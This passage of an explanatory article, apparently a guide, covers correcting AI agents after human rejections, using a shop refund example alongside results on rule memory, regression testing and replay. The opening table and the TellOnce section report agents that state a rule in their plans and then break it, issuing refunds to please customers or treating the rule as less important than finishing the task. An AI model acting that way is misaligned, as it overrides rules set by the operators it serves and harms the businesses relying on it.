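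| Obedience | The final action follows the rule | The model notes in its plan that the return is late, then issues the refund anyway to please the customer |

If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the correction gets through all four in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66$$

of cases. The product is exact if each rate counts only the cases that got through the earlier steps. If a team measures each step separately across all cases, it also has to assume that the failures are independent. When the same awkward cases fail at every step, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9, and when no two failures fall on the same case, it drops to 0.6.

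A single weak step lowers the overall success rate more than several slightly imperfect ones. If obedience succeeds only half the time and the other steps stay at 0.9, the overall rate is about 0.36. Perfecting the search would raise it only to 0.41, while raising obedience to 0.9 would bring it to 0.66, so it is worth finding out which step fails before spending money on better search.

### When the new fact gets lost

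Some decisions need several lookups, which gives the first steps more chances to fail. The shop's agent may have to look up the order's product, then the product's returns policy, then the policy's window. *HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections on questions that need two to four such lookups. Its system stores each fact whole, as a link that can join more than two entities, unlike a triple. It breaks a question into parts, searches for facts about each part, and has a language model answer the parts in order. The benchmark changes some of the facts in each chain of lookups, so the right answer depends on the new ones.

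With the fewest edits in the store, GPT-4o-mini answered 93.9 per cent of questions correctly but got every step right in only 74.6 per cent. It therefore reached the right answer despite a wrong step in about a fifth of the questions. A team that checks only final answers would count these as successes. When the store held the edits for all 3,000 questions, final-answer accuracy fell to 74.6 per cent.

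In their error analysis, Chan and colleagues describe two ways the system can fail after a successful edit. One is a retrieval failure. For example, one question required the director of Michael Scheuer's employer, and the (deliberately false) edits made the BBC his employer and Narendra Modi its director. The system found the employer, but then retrieved a fact about William Le Baron Jenney, because it also mentioned the BBC, instead of the fact about the director.

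The other question asked for the best-known work by the author of the play *Our Town*. The edits had made Geoffrey Chaucer the author and *Shaman King* his best-known work. This time the search found the new fact, but the prompt also contained a fact from the previous step, and the model answered incorrectly.

Chan and colleagues attribute both errors to the search and the model, not the edit, but a customer can get the wrong refund either way. They give one example of each error and no counts, so it's unclear which is more common. They also suggest that incomplete search results make the model fall back on outdated memory, but they don't measure how often this happens. Anand's test with conflicting documents is better evidence on the preference step, and it also showed that editing a model's weights can make it worse at choosing between sources.

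Retrieving more facts doesn't solve the problem. Chan and colleagues tried retrieving 1, 30 and 60 candidates for each part of a question, and a single candidate gave the highest accuracy in most settings. If the shop's agent retrieves every policy that mentions refunds, its prompt is more likely to contain the right rule, but it will also contain the holiday and warranty policies, which the agent could confuse with that rule.

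With all the edits loaded, storing the facts as triples lowered the share of questions with every step right from 69.6 to 39.7 per cent. A worked example suggests that part of this drop came from failed edits. The system added a new triple in which a football club "is associated" with basketball, but did not remove the old triple, which used the relation "sport". Withdrawing the old entry avoids this problem in any format.

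### Rules in view but not followed

The diagnostic that Zhou and colleagues ran for TellOnce, their system for correcting coding agents, shows the last two steps more clearly. TellOnce stores written rules instead of a graph, but the experiment is still relevant because a graph entry also reaches the model as text in its prompt, and the model has to act on it.

The team started with 32 long transcripts of one user's work with coding agents over about two months. From these it extracted 142 cases in which an agent had violated a preference that the user expressed in a correction. It turned 19 cases into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its debugging files before stopping. The other 123 cases supplied the rules and memories. The task prompts left out the preferences under test. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

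| What the agent received | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved for the task | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, checked during the task | 70.1% |

When all 29 rules were in the prompt, so that retrieval couldn't fail, the agents still failed 45 per cent of the checks. Without any rules they failed 68.4 per cent, so including them all removed only about a third of the failures. Showing just the relevant rules didn't help, which suggests that the agents' main difficulty wasn't working out which rules applied. Most of the failures seem to come from how agents prioritise and follow rules. Zhou and colleagues saw agents repeat a rule in their plans and then not carry it out, or treat it as less important than finishing the task.

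Checking the rules during the task removed more than half of the original failures. That condition also added structure to the rules, so the diagnostic doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the wording. The percentages don't estimate how often agents obey rules in general, because the sample is small and the team chose preferences that had repeatedly caused friction for one person. A refund limit may be harder to neglect than a tidying habit, because it decides the outcome of the task.

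### Checking an action before it happens

TellOnce prepares a check for a rule by specifying when the rule applies, what evidence the check needs, and what counts as a violation. Ordinary code can check simple requirements, such as a word limit, and a language model judges the rest. Before a check goes live, the system generates three to nine example cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if these labels and the check's own results all match the expected answers.

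At the shop, the check should run when the agent proposes to issue a refund, because a later check can't bring the money back. It would need the purchase date and the condition of the goods. It would find a violation and block the refund for the working kettle at 45 days, but would find no violation for the faulty headset at 40 days. If nobody has recorded whether the goods work, the result is "unknown". TellOnce then reminds the agent but lets it proceed, so a shop might prefer to hold the refund until someone asks the customer.

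Many rules can't be checked this way. In a separate test of 31 rules, the system couldn't observe enough to judge 19 of them reliably, and it correctly declined to build checks for those. It built working checks for 8 of the other 12. The refund rule is a good candidate because it depends on a date and a recorded fault, while "be polite to upset customers" would be much harder to check.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether corrections lasted by having three simulated users, each a language model with a hidden list of preferences, correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. The tasks from ClawArena are long and take place in a workspace whose files change, while those from MemoryArena involve planning group travel. The table shows the share of answers that violated at least one of the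 user's preferences. PGMem, which keeps its memories in a graph, was the strongest rival system.

| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | TellOnce's rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
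| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

The last two columns use the same learned rules, so the difference between them comes from checking and revising. The gain was 15 to 16 percentage points on ClawArena, but at most 2.7 points in travel planning, where the written rules already worked well. The agents' task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. Even with checks, more than a third of the ClawArena answers violated a preference. Some of those violations may involve preferences that no correction had covered during the learning tasks, since the scoring used each user's full list of preferences.

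The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. The team compared its simulation method with 790 moments from five researchers' real sessions. The simulator issued a correction at 95 per cent of the moments when the researcher had done so, and issued none at 94 per cent of the others. But its correction matched the researcher's preference only 67 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers. This gives TellOnce an advantage over its rivals, because an answer that has passed a check by one model is more likely to score well with the same model.

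Retrieval also becomes harder as corrections accumulate. On 16 test tasks, TellOnce selected 93.3 per cent of the relevant rules when its library held 47 rules, but 80.0 per cent when it held 497. The share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 84.8 to 70.2 per cent. If the other three steps in the refund example each stayed at 0.9, the drop from 93.3 to 80.0 per cent would lower the overall success rate from about 0.68 to 0.58.

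### Deciding when an entry applies

It is often hard to tell from a customer's message which rule the agent will need, but the agent's proposed action may make it obvious. Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues (2026), in *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge*, used this idea for agents that answer questions by writing database queries. Their system draws on an agent's past mistakes to produce "tribal knowledge", their name for written statements that correct the agent's misconceptions about how to query a database. In their example, an agent asked for average sales by brand naturally uses the "brand" column of a sales table, but that column is often empty. The agent should use the "name" column, which reliably begins with the brand.

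The correction is "use name to find the brand". The system stores it with applicability conditions, which are features of a query that suggest the correction may be needed. The agent first drafts a query, and a program extracts four kinds of feature from it: the commands, tables, columns and types of data it uses. If $A_k(x)$ is the list of values that entry $k$ gives for feature $x$, and $F_q(x)$ is the list found in draft $q$, the entry matches when

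$$A_k(x) = * \quad\text{or}\quad A_k(x) \cap F_q(x) \neq \varnothing \qquad \text{for every feature } x$$

The asterisk matches any value, and the second condition is met when the two lists share at least one value. A language model then removes matching entries that seem irrelevant, and the agent receives the rest as feedback on its draft.

The shop could attach the late-returns rule to any draft action that issues a refund, with an asterisk to match any product. The agent would then receive the rule for the kettle even if the customer never used the word "return". It would also receive the rule for the faulty headset, which is fine because the rule includes the exception. If someone entered "headset" instead of the asterisk, the condition wouldn't match the kettle, and the agent would repeat the old mistake even though the rule was correct.

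Agarwal and colleagues built 80 entries from training questions and tested different ways of using them on 101 new questions, with GPT-4.1 as the model.

| How the agent received the knowledge | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No knowledge | 27.7% |
| Entries similar to the question, shown before drafting | 31.7% |
| All 80 entries | 35.6% |
| Entries similar to the question, as feedback on the whole draft | 35.7% |
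| Entries matching the whole draft, as feedback on the whole draft | 39.7% |
| Entries matching each part of the draft, as feedback on that part | 44.6% |

The same knowledge raised accuracy by 4 percentage points or by almost 17, depending on when the agent received it and how the system chose it. One point is about one question here, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. On a second set of questions, accuracy was 30.2 per cent when the system showed every entry and 34.6 per cent when it selected entries by conditions.

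Selection helped much more here than in the TellOnce diagnostic, where giving the agent only the relevant rules worked no better than giving it all 29. One likely reason is that 80 entries are harder to sort through than 29. The feedback also concerned a specific part of a draft, which made it easier for the agent to tell where to apply it.

Applicability conditions also seem to limit side effects. The system fixed about 18 of the 101 questions and broke about one that the agent had previously answered correctly. Methods that retrieved past queries by similarity broke about three, and their net gain was only 2 to 4 points. In one example, the agent copied a product-category filter from an old query merely because the query contained it. This is a failure of recognition, because the agent mistook a detail of one case for a general rule.

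To build each entry, the system compares the agent's wrong query with a correct one and changes the wrong query one clause at a time until it gives the right result. It then writes a general lesson from the changes that mattered. At the shop, the reviewer would therefore need to supply a replacement action as well as click "reject".

### Reusing past repairs

Storing repairs is simpler than turning each one into a rule, but the measured gains are smaller. Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, tested stored repairs with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes database queries and gets up to seven more attempts when its first one fails. Their system, MERIT, leaves the model's weights unchanged and saves the final successful repair for each question, or the last failed attempt if nothing worked. When a later query fails, it retrieves up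 to three successful repairs and one failed attempt, prioritizing those from the same type of error.

| Method | Correct on Spider | Correct on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 58.90% | 38.40% |
| Repair without memory of other questions | 66.34% | 47.35% |
| Repair with written reflections on past failures | 68.38% | 51.24% |
| Repair with plain retrieval of past cases | 69.79% | 48.15% |
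| MERIT | 69.79% | 48.44% |

MERIT scored 3.45 points higher on Spider than repair without this memory, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.97 to 4.96. On BIRD, which has larger and more specialised databases, it scored 1.09 points higher, but the interval was 0.00 to 2.17, so there may be no real improvement. MERIT also used about twice as much text per run as repair without memory, because the retrieved cases lengthen every prompt.

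Sorting repairs by error type did not reliably improve on plain retrieval. MERIT's classifier chose the right type only about 48 per cent of the time. On Spider, 85 per cent of the first failures belonged to a single type, queries that ran but returned the wrong result, so the label could do little to narrow the search. Agarwal and colleagues use more specific conditions, which a program can read directly from the draft.

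Past repairs were more useful when they came from the same database. Retrieving repairs only from other databases lowered accuracy by 0.93 points on Spider and 2.74 on BIRD. A shop's own past refund cases should therefore help more than another company's.

These gains also depended on unusually good feedback, since the agent found out after every attempt whether its result was correct. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that with many working databases, the only feedback is error messages or delayed confirmation from a user. A query can be wrong, or a refund can break the shop's policy, without causing an error.

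Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring agents, reports a much larger improvement in *Building a self-improving agent on a context graph of human disagreement*. In its demonstration, an agent reviewed purchase requests against the buyer's procedures and a list of approved suppliers. A simulated reviewer with years of institutional knowledge agreed with the agent on 70 of 130 requests (53.8 per cent). The system looked for patterns in the disagreements and added them to the settings the agent reads while it works. After four rounds, Arize reports agreement on 108 of 130 requests (83.1 per cent), without any fine-tuning.

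This is a vendor's claim about its own demonstration, and agreement with a simulated reviewer doesn't show that the agent's decisions were right. The figures also don't show whether the final 130 requests were new to the agent. If the agent had seen them before, it could have reached 83.1 per cent by storing the reviewer's answers to 38 of the 60 disputed requests, without learning anything it could apply to new purchases.

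## Testing a correction before release

The shop needs to test the corrected refund agent on cases that weren't used in the correction. An agent that has memorised a reviewer's answers will pass any test made from the same cases, even if it hasn't learned the shop's policy. The shop also needs to compare the new agent with the old one case by case, because the overall score can rise even if the new agent makes mistakes that the old one didn't.

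### Five groups of cases

The reviewer's rejection supplies only the top row of this table. Someone has to write the other cases or find them in the log.

| Group | Example | Right decision | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected case | Working headset, 40 days | Refuse | The correction is too weak or never reached the agent |
| Reworded versions | The same return, but the customer writes only "I don't need this any more" | Refuse | The correction depends on the wording |
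| New in-scope cases | Working kettle, 45 days | Refuse | The agent learned about headsets and not about late returns |
| Near misses | Working headset, 29 days; faulty headset, 40 days | Refund | The agent applies the correction too widely |
| Unrelated work | A customer changes a delivery address | Change the address | The update damaged another skill |

An agent can handle the refund limit correctly (the headset at 29 days) and still get the exception wrong (the faulty headset). Failures on unrelated work are the hardest to trace because they may have nothing to do with refunds.

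A single recorded case tests very little of a rule. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) recorded six incidents in which an agent's tool did something unsafe, such as issuing a refund whose amount came from the order number. They wrote a safer version of each tool, then made 192 small changes to the safer code, such as replacing "more than" with "at least". Tests built from the recordings caught 51 of the changes. No test built from those recordings could have caught another 110, because those changes made no difference on the one input recorded for each incident. Similarly, a test using a headset returned after 40 days can't distinguish a 30-day limit from a 35-day one. Tests using working goods returned on days 30 and 31 would confirm the 30-day limit, since the shop accepts the first return and refuses the second.

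The shop should score each group of test cases separately, as the RippleEdits benchmark does for edited facts. If 80 of 100 test cases are unrelated work and only 5 are near misses, an agent that fails every near miss can still score 95 per cent overall.

### Keeping test cases out of training

Suppose the shop has 50 rejections and a language model writes ten versions of each. If someone shuffles the 500 cases and sets a fifth aside for testing, almost every test case will have another version of the same rejection in the training data, so the agent could score well by recognising the 50 original cases. The chance that all nine other versions of a given test case also land in the test set is about $0.2^9$, or one in two million.

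The remedy is to divide the rejections before writing the variants, so that every version of a rejection goes to the same side. Messages from the same conversation or about the same order should also stay together. Corrections that don't involve training need the same separation. If an editor reads a rejection while writing a rule, that rejection and its variants can show that the rule works where she expected it to, but not how well it works on new cases. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing agents that update themselves, keeps validation and test tasks out of the material behind each update, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that the agent had adapted to those tasks.

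Some test cases should come from later dates than the training cases. If the shop randomly splits one month's log, the training and test cases will share the same promotions, the same faulty batch of kettles and the same customers' complaints about it. The released agent will face next month's products and messages, so training on rejections up to the end of September and testing on October cases is closer to how it will be used. Someone has to label each October case by the policy that applied to the purchase, because the shop may have changed its rules in between. The shop still needs to measure how often the error recurs after release.

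### Turning rejections into regression tests

Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback* describes a monthly routine for building such a test set:

1. Collect the month's rejections.
2. Keep those for which the reviewer gave a clear reason.
3. Choose 100 that cover different kinds of request.
4. For each one, extract the customer's request, the rejected proposal and the right action.
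5. Add these to the existing regression tests.

Before releasing a change to the agent's prompt, the team runs the new version on the whole test set. If it fails on tests from recent rejections, the guidance is not to deploy it. In one example, an agent refunds the list price of $129.99 when the customer paid a discounted $79.99. The team changes the prompt so that the agent refunds the amount paid, and adds a test for returning a discounted product.

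This routine makes it harder for an old mistake to come back unnoticed, but the new tests come only from rejected cases, so they can miss a correction that is too broad. To catch that, the shop would have to add cases the agent already handles correctly, especially ones that resemble the rejected cases. The team also uses the same rejections to decide how to change the prompt, so passing those tests doesn't show that the change works on new cases.

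The tests can also contain wrong answers. Microsoft's sample code labels every rejected proposal "incorrect", although T-Tech found that more than a third of the proposals its operators rejected were acceptable. If the record doesn't give the right action, the code uses the reviewer's comment instead, and a comment such as "customer is outside warranty period" explains an error without stating what to do. A rejection with a category but no comment still passes the code's filter, so it can become a test with no right answer. Someone should read each new test before it can block a release.

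### Replaying the decisions that used a triple

When someone edits a knowledge graph, the team can look for past decisions that the edit could change. Suppose the shop corrects its return window from 45 days to 30 because 45 was a typo. If the log records which triples the agent read for each decision, the team can find every decision that used the old one and rerun those cases.

Suppose there are 400 such decisions, all about goods returned within 45 days. In 340 of them, the customer returned the goods within 30 days, so the refund should stand. Another 45 involve working goods returned between days 31 and 45, which the agent should now refuse to refund. The last 15 involve faulty goods returned in the same period, which it should still refund. A correct edit therefore changes 45 decisions. If the editor has forgotten the exception for faulty goods, the replay changes 60, and the extra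 15 show her mistake before it affects any customer.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software for this kind of lookup, called a "blast-radius" query. The query starts from a faulty input and follows recorded links to the runs that the input affected. With 10 million links, 99 per cent of queries took no more than about 45 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. Gaps in the log are a bigger problem. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and tool call, but on average only 65 per cent of all the evidence it should have captured, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. If the agent learned the return window through an unrecorded event, the decision could be missing from the list.

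The search also has to cover anything that people or programs have derived from the triple, such as a stored last return date. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured the effect of leaving derived material in a graph that a language model had built from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of which had since been retracted. Before any cleanup, 32.2 per cent of searches of the graph returned something that, by Choudhary's test, the remaining abstracts no longer supported. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted abstracts lowered this to 28.0 per cent. Most of the unsupported results came from links and summaries built on those facts.

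No past decision has used a new entry, so if the editor adds a rule about faulty goods, a list of decisions that read the old triple may omit cases that the new rule affects. The team can find these cases by running the new search on logged requests and noting where it returns the new rule.

### Rerunning only part of a case

In a replay, the team wants to change only the triple. Chawla and Koul's system records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. The team then chooses which steps to rerun and takes the rest from the record. To test the return-window correction, it could reuse the recorded customer message and order details, then rerun the graph search and the model. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), which examines agents in biomedical research, similarly resumes a run from the state saved before the agent read the outdated value. If the replay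 starts later, the agent's notes may still contain the old value.

The record has to preserve the facts as they were when the agent acted. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a later lookup may return a different value. Using the current date can cause the same problem. If a customer returned a headset after 20 days and the team replays the case three months later with today's date, the return will appear to have come after about 110 days and the agent will refuse the refund. Chawla and Koul warn that their replay isn't faithful when a step reads something outside its recorded input, such as a clock or a database.

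A replay also mustn't send the customer a second refund. *DNative-Twin* (2026) avoids repeating such actions by running the decision on a copy of the system. In its purchase-request example, the copy reuses the recorded supplier alert, policy version and budget without placing another order.

The team should compare the agent's evidence as well as its decisions before and after the correction. For example, a working kettle returned after 60 days is refused under either return window. But if the corrected agent now cites the holiday policy, it has refused the return for the wrong reason and may get the next case wrong. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* recommends recording what an agent reads and cites, because an unchanged decision can hide a change in the evidence behind it.

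Chawla and Koul's tests failed on the unsafe code and passed on the safe version for all six incidents. They had written the incidents, fixes and tests together and simulated the model's responses, so the results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would reproduce a real agent's long and variable runs.

### Why fine-tuning gives no complete list

Fine-tuning leaves no such entry to look up. Training on the headset case could change a reply about delivery addresses, and nothing in the log would show the connection. Gradient overlap only roughly predicts which replies will change.

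Models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image-recognition models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, yet they gave different answers on 10.4 per cent of the test images. A fine-tuned agent starts from the old agent's weights, so it should usually differ less from the old agent than these two models did from each other.

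The team therefore has to sample. One option is to give the new model the recorded tool outputs from past cases and compare its conclusions with the old ones, a method *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay. This tests real cases without touching live systems. It works less well when the new model makes a tool call the old one never made, because the record has no output for it.

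A clean sample doesn't prove that there are no regressions. If the true regression rate were 1 per cent, a random sample of 300 decisions would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. In a shop that makes 10,000 decisions a month, a 1 per cent rate would mean 100 new mistakes a month. The team can improve its chances of finding regressions by adding near misses and expensive decisions to the test, but it should report those results separately from the random sample.

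### Counting repairs and regressions separately

Regressions are also called pass-to-fail cases, and repairs are called fail-to-pass cases. If $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ are 1 when the agents pass case $x$ and 0 when they fail, the counts are

$$\text{P2F} = \sum_x \mathbb{1}\{p_{\text{old}}(x) = 1,\; p_{\text{new}}(x) = 0\}$$

$$\text{F2P} = \sum_x \mathbb{1}\{p_{\text{old}}(x) = 0,\; p_{\text{new}}(x) = 1\}$$

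An overall score reflects only F2P minus P2F.

The counts come from research on replacing one model with another. Yan and colleagues call regressions "negative flips" and divide them by the total number of cases to get a negative flip rate. Their example is photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels pictures that the old version got right. When they replaced AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, with a much more accurate one, the labels for about 3 per cent of the test images still went from right to wrong.

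They also showed that training can reduce regressions without improving accuracy. Their method trains the new model to match the old one's outputs more closely, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. When they trained the same small model twice, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate stayed at about 30 per cent.

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same counts to agents. It runs the current agent on a development set (the cases used to find faults), looks for patterns in the failures, and writes one proposed update to the prompt, code or tools. It then runs the updated agent on the same cases. Under its release rule, regressions are the main danger and repairs are evidence in favour of the update, though the repairs should be concentrated on the fault it was meant to fix. The rule has no fixed thresholds, so each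 team has to decide how many regressions it will accept.

On StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the rule accepted an update with 38 repairs and 4 regressions. It rejected a later one with 42 repairs and 28 regressions, although that update would have raised the score by a net 14 cases. The 28 regressions were 4 per cent of the cases that had been passing. The rejected update's improvements matched its stated aim at a rate of 41 per cent, compared with 74 to 92 per cent for the accepted updates.

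Zhang also ran the process without the release rule on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites.

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs on the development set | 214 | 230 |
| Regressions on the development set | 18 | 95 |
| Final pass rate on the development set | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Final score on the test set | 34.2% | 35.0% |

On test score alone, the version without the rule looks slightly better, by 0.8 points, even though it caused five times as many regressions along the way. That difference is probably too small to matter. In Zhang's main results, the full system scores 35.5 per cent on the same benchmark, higher than either score in this comparison.

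The regressions were counted on the development set, so they don't show how many working cases the updates broke elsewhere. The large gap between development and test scores is a reason for caution, though the two may use different measures. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the pass rates. Both versions started from the same agent, and the one with the rule gained a net 196 cases while the other gained 135, yet the version with the rule finished with the lower pass rate. The comparison supports counting regressions separately, but it is weak evidence for how much the rule helps.

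### What a net gain of 14 cases means

McNemar's test checks whether repairs outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain. It ignores the cases on which the two agents agree. If the update made no overall difference, a changed case would be equally likely to go either way. For the rejected update with 42 repairs and 28 regressions, the test gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{F2P} - \text{P2F})^2}{\text{F2P} + \text{P2F}} = \frac{(42 - 28)^2}{42 + 28} = \frac{196}{70} = 2.8$$

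The p-value is about 0.09, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. The evidence for an improvement is too weak by the usual 5 per cent standard. For the accepted update with 38 repairs and 4 regressions, the statistic is 27.5 and the p-value is far below 0.001.

A significant result still wouldn't justify the release. With 420 repairs and 280 regressions, McNemar's statistic would be 28 and the net gain would almost certainly be real, but the update would also have broken 280 cases that used to work. The test compares only the two counts and doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does.

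At the shop, the repairs and the regressions affect different customers. Suppose the 42 repairs are late returns that the agent used to refund by mistake, and the 28 regressions are returns of faulty goods that it now wrongly refuses. If the average regression costs more than 1.5 times ($42/28$) what the average repair saves, the update does more harm than good. People may also have stopped checking decisions that the old agent handled reliably, so new mistakes there could go unnoticed for longer. The shop can avoid this trade-off by keeping the old version until a revised update makes the repairs without the regressions.

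### Differences that arise by chance

An agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next with no change to the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes. Some apparent regressions are therefore just chance. If the unchanged agent passes case $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the runs are independent, two runs will produce on average

$$\sum_i q_i(1 - q_i)$$

pass-to-fail cases, and the same number of fail-to-pass cases. Suppose the shop has 1,000 test cases, of which the agent always passes 800 and passes the other 200 nine times in ten. Running the same agent twice would then produce about $200 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18$ false regressions. If a corrected agent showed 28 regressions on these cases, perhaps 10 would be due to the update.

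To estimate this background rate, the team should run the unchanged agent twice under the same conditions as the comparison. McNemar's test doesn't provide this rate because it treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much a repeat run would differ. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which used the test on agents that fix software, notes this limitation. The researchers therefore repeated some of their experiments.

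Zhang reports no repeat run of the unchanged agent, which would have shown how many regressions arise by chance. However, nine of the eleven updates tested on StableToolBench had five regressions or fewer. Chance differences would have affected all eleven comparisons, so the rejected update probably caused most of its 28 regressions.

How much an agent's results vary between runs depends on the task. *ARIA* (2026) ran an unchanged agent five times on each of six tests of a car's infotainment system, and only three tests gave the same outcome every time. Short tests were stable, while those that needed more than seven navigation steps varied more. The differences came mainly from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict, so a team should count unfinished runs separately from wrong verdicts.

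A graph built by a language model can vary too. Choudhary built a graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the 61 retracted abstracts changed only 6,248 items. If the shop rebuilt its whole graph after each correction, it couldn't tell which differences between the old and new graphs the correction had caused. Editing the existing graph avoids this problem.

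Repeating every case many times is expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a 10-point fall in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, or about 5,000 runs for 50 scenarios, if the test allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing the fall. He also proposes adding an "inconclusive" verdict to pass and fail, for tests with too few runs to decide.

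To reduce the number of runs, testers can run both agents once on every case, then repeat only the cases whose result changed. If the old agent passes a case in all five runs and the new one fails it in all five, the regression is almost certainly real. This method misses cases where the new agent has become less reliable but happened to pass on the first run.

Chance failures also complicate Microsoft's rule against deploying an update that fails on recent rejections. If an agent passes each of 100 tests 99 per cent of the time, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least one. A team that blocks every such update will therefore reject good ones, but rerunning the tests until they pass will eventually let bad ones through. It is better to decide in advance how many times to repeat a failed test and how many of those repeats the agent must pass.

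### How a test set wears out

Each time a team uses a test result to choose its next change, the test set influences the agent, even if none of its cases enter the training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random features and a random label of 1 or −1. Since the features were unrelated to the labels, no method could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

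They kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both the training and holdout sets and was large enough in each. They then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data into one predictor. It appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on the holdout set, but that estimate was too high because they had also used the holdout records to choose the features. On fresh data, the predictor was no better than guessing.

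The shop could also mislead itself more simply, by treating the best version's test score as its real accuracy. Suppose it trains 20 versions of the agent, each correct 90 per cent of the time, tests them all on the same 100 cases and releases the one with the highest score. If their errors are independent, that version will score about 95 or 96 per cent on average, although it is no more accurate than the others.

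Dwork and colleagues' program makes it safer to reuse a holdout set. It compares the scores on the training and holdout data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ too much, it reports the holdout score with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The person choosing the next change therefore learns very little about the holdout cases. In the random-data experiment, this prevented the false result. But that experiment had 10,000 holdout records, and the shop may have only a few hundred labelled cases, so collecting new ones is simpler.

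The regression tests can stay in use because they are meant to catch known mistakes. To estimate how well the correction carries over to new cases, the shop should keep a second test set that nobody looks at while choosing between versions. Zhang does this, running the test set only once, on the final agent. If the shop changes the agent again because of the result, it needs fresh cases for the next estimate.

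### Testing every update in a series

An agent that improves after one correction may get worse after the next. Zheng and colleagues tested methods that let an agent revise its harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and other software around the model, without changing the model's weights. In their main experiment, an agent using a method called AHE worked through 80 training tasks five times, updating its harness after every 20 tasks. After each pass, the researchers stopped the updates and reran the agent on all 80 tasks.

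Of the 80 tasks, the original agent solved 34 and the final one solved 43, having gained 13 and lost 4. After the fourth pass, however, the agent solved only 6, mainly because an update had broken how the software assembled messages. The fifth pass repaired this, and many tasks recovered at once. If the team had tested only the tasks that prompted its latest update before releasing the fourth version, it might not have known how much it had broken.

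The number of tasks used for each update also mattered. The table shows how many of the 35 validation tasks the agent solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tasks per update | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 8 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 40 | 13 | 14 |
| 80 | 15 | 9 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that small batches gave the updating agent too little evidence and more chances to introduce faults, while large ones contained more than it could analyse properly. The starting agent appears to be the same in each setting, but its scores differ by up to two tasks, so the gain of one task with batches of 40 means little. The other changes are larger, but one run per setting isn't enough to recommend a batch size.

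In another run, all the training tasks came from a single benchmark of expert-level questions. The agent solved 47.3 per cent of its held-out test tasks after the third pass, but the final version solved none. The team had saved every version, so it could go back to the third. When the shop corrects its refund agent each month, it should run the tests from all earlier corrections on the new version. It should also keep the last version that passed so that it can restore it.

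## Checking that a correction holds on later cases

A month after the shop releases its corrected refund agent, the shop's reviewers are rejecting far fewer late refunds. The agent may have learned the 30-day rule, but rejections can also fall when nothing has been fixed.

### Why rejections fall

For any one mistake, the number of rejections to expect in a month is

$$\text{rejections} = N \times h \times e \times d$$

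$N$ is the number of in-scope cases that arrive, $h$ is the share the agent decides itself, $e$ is the share of those it gets wrong, and $d$ is the chance that a reviewer sees the mistake and objects. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 50 of them (0.5 per cent) concern working goods returned after 30 days. Each of the four changes below would cut rejections from 20 to 4.

| Situation | Late returns ($N$) | Decided by the agent ($h$) | Wrong ($e$) | Noticed ($d$) | Rejections |
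|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 50 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 20 |
| Fewer late returns arrive | 10 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| Reviewers stop objecting | 50 | 100% | 50% | 16% | 4 |
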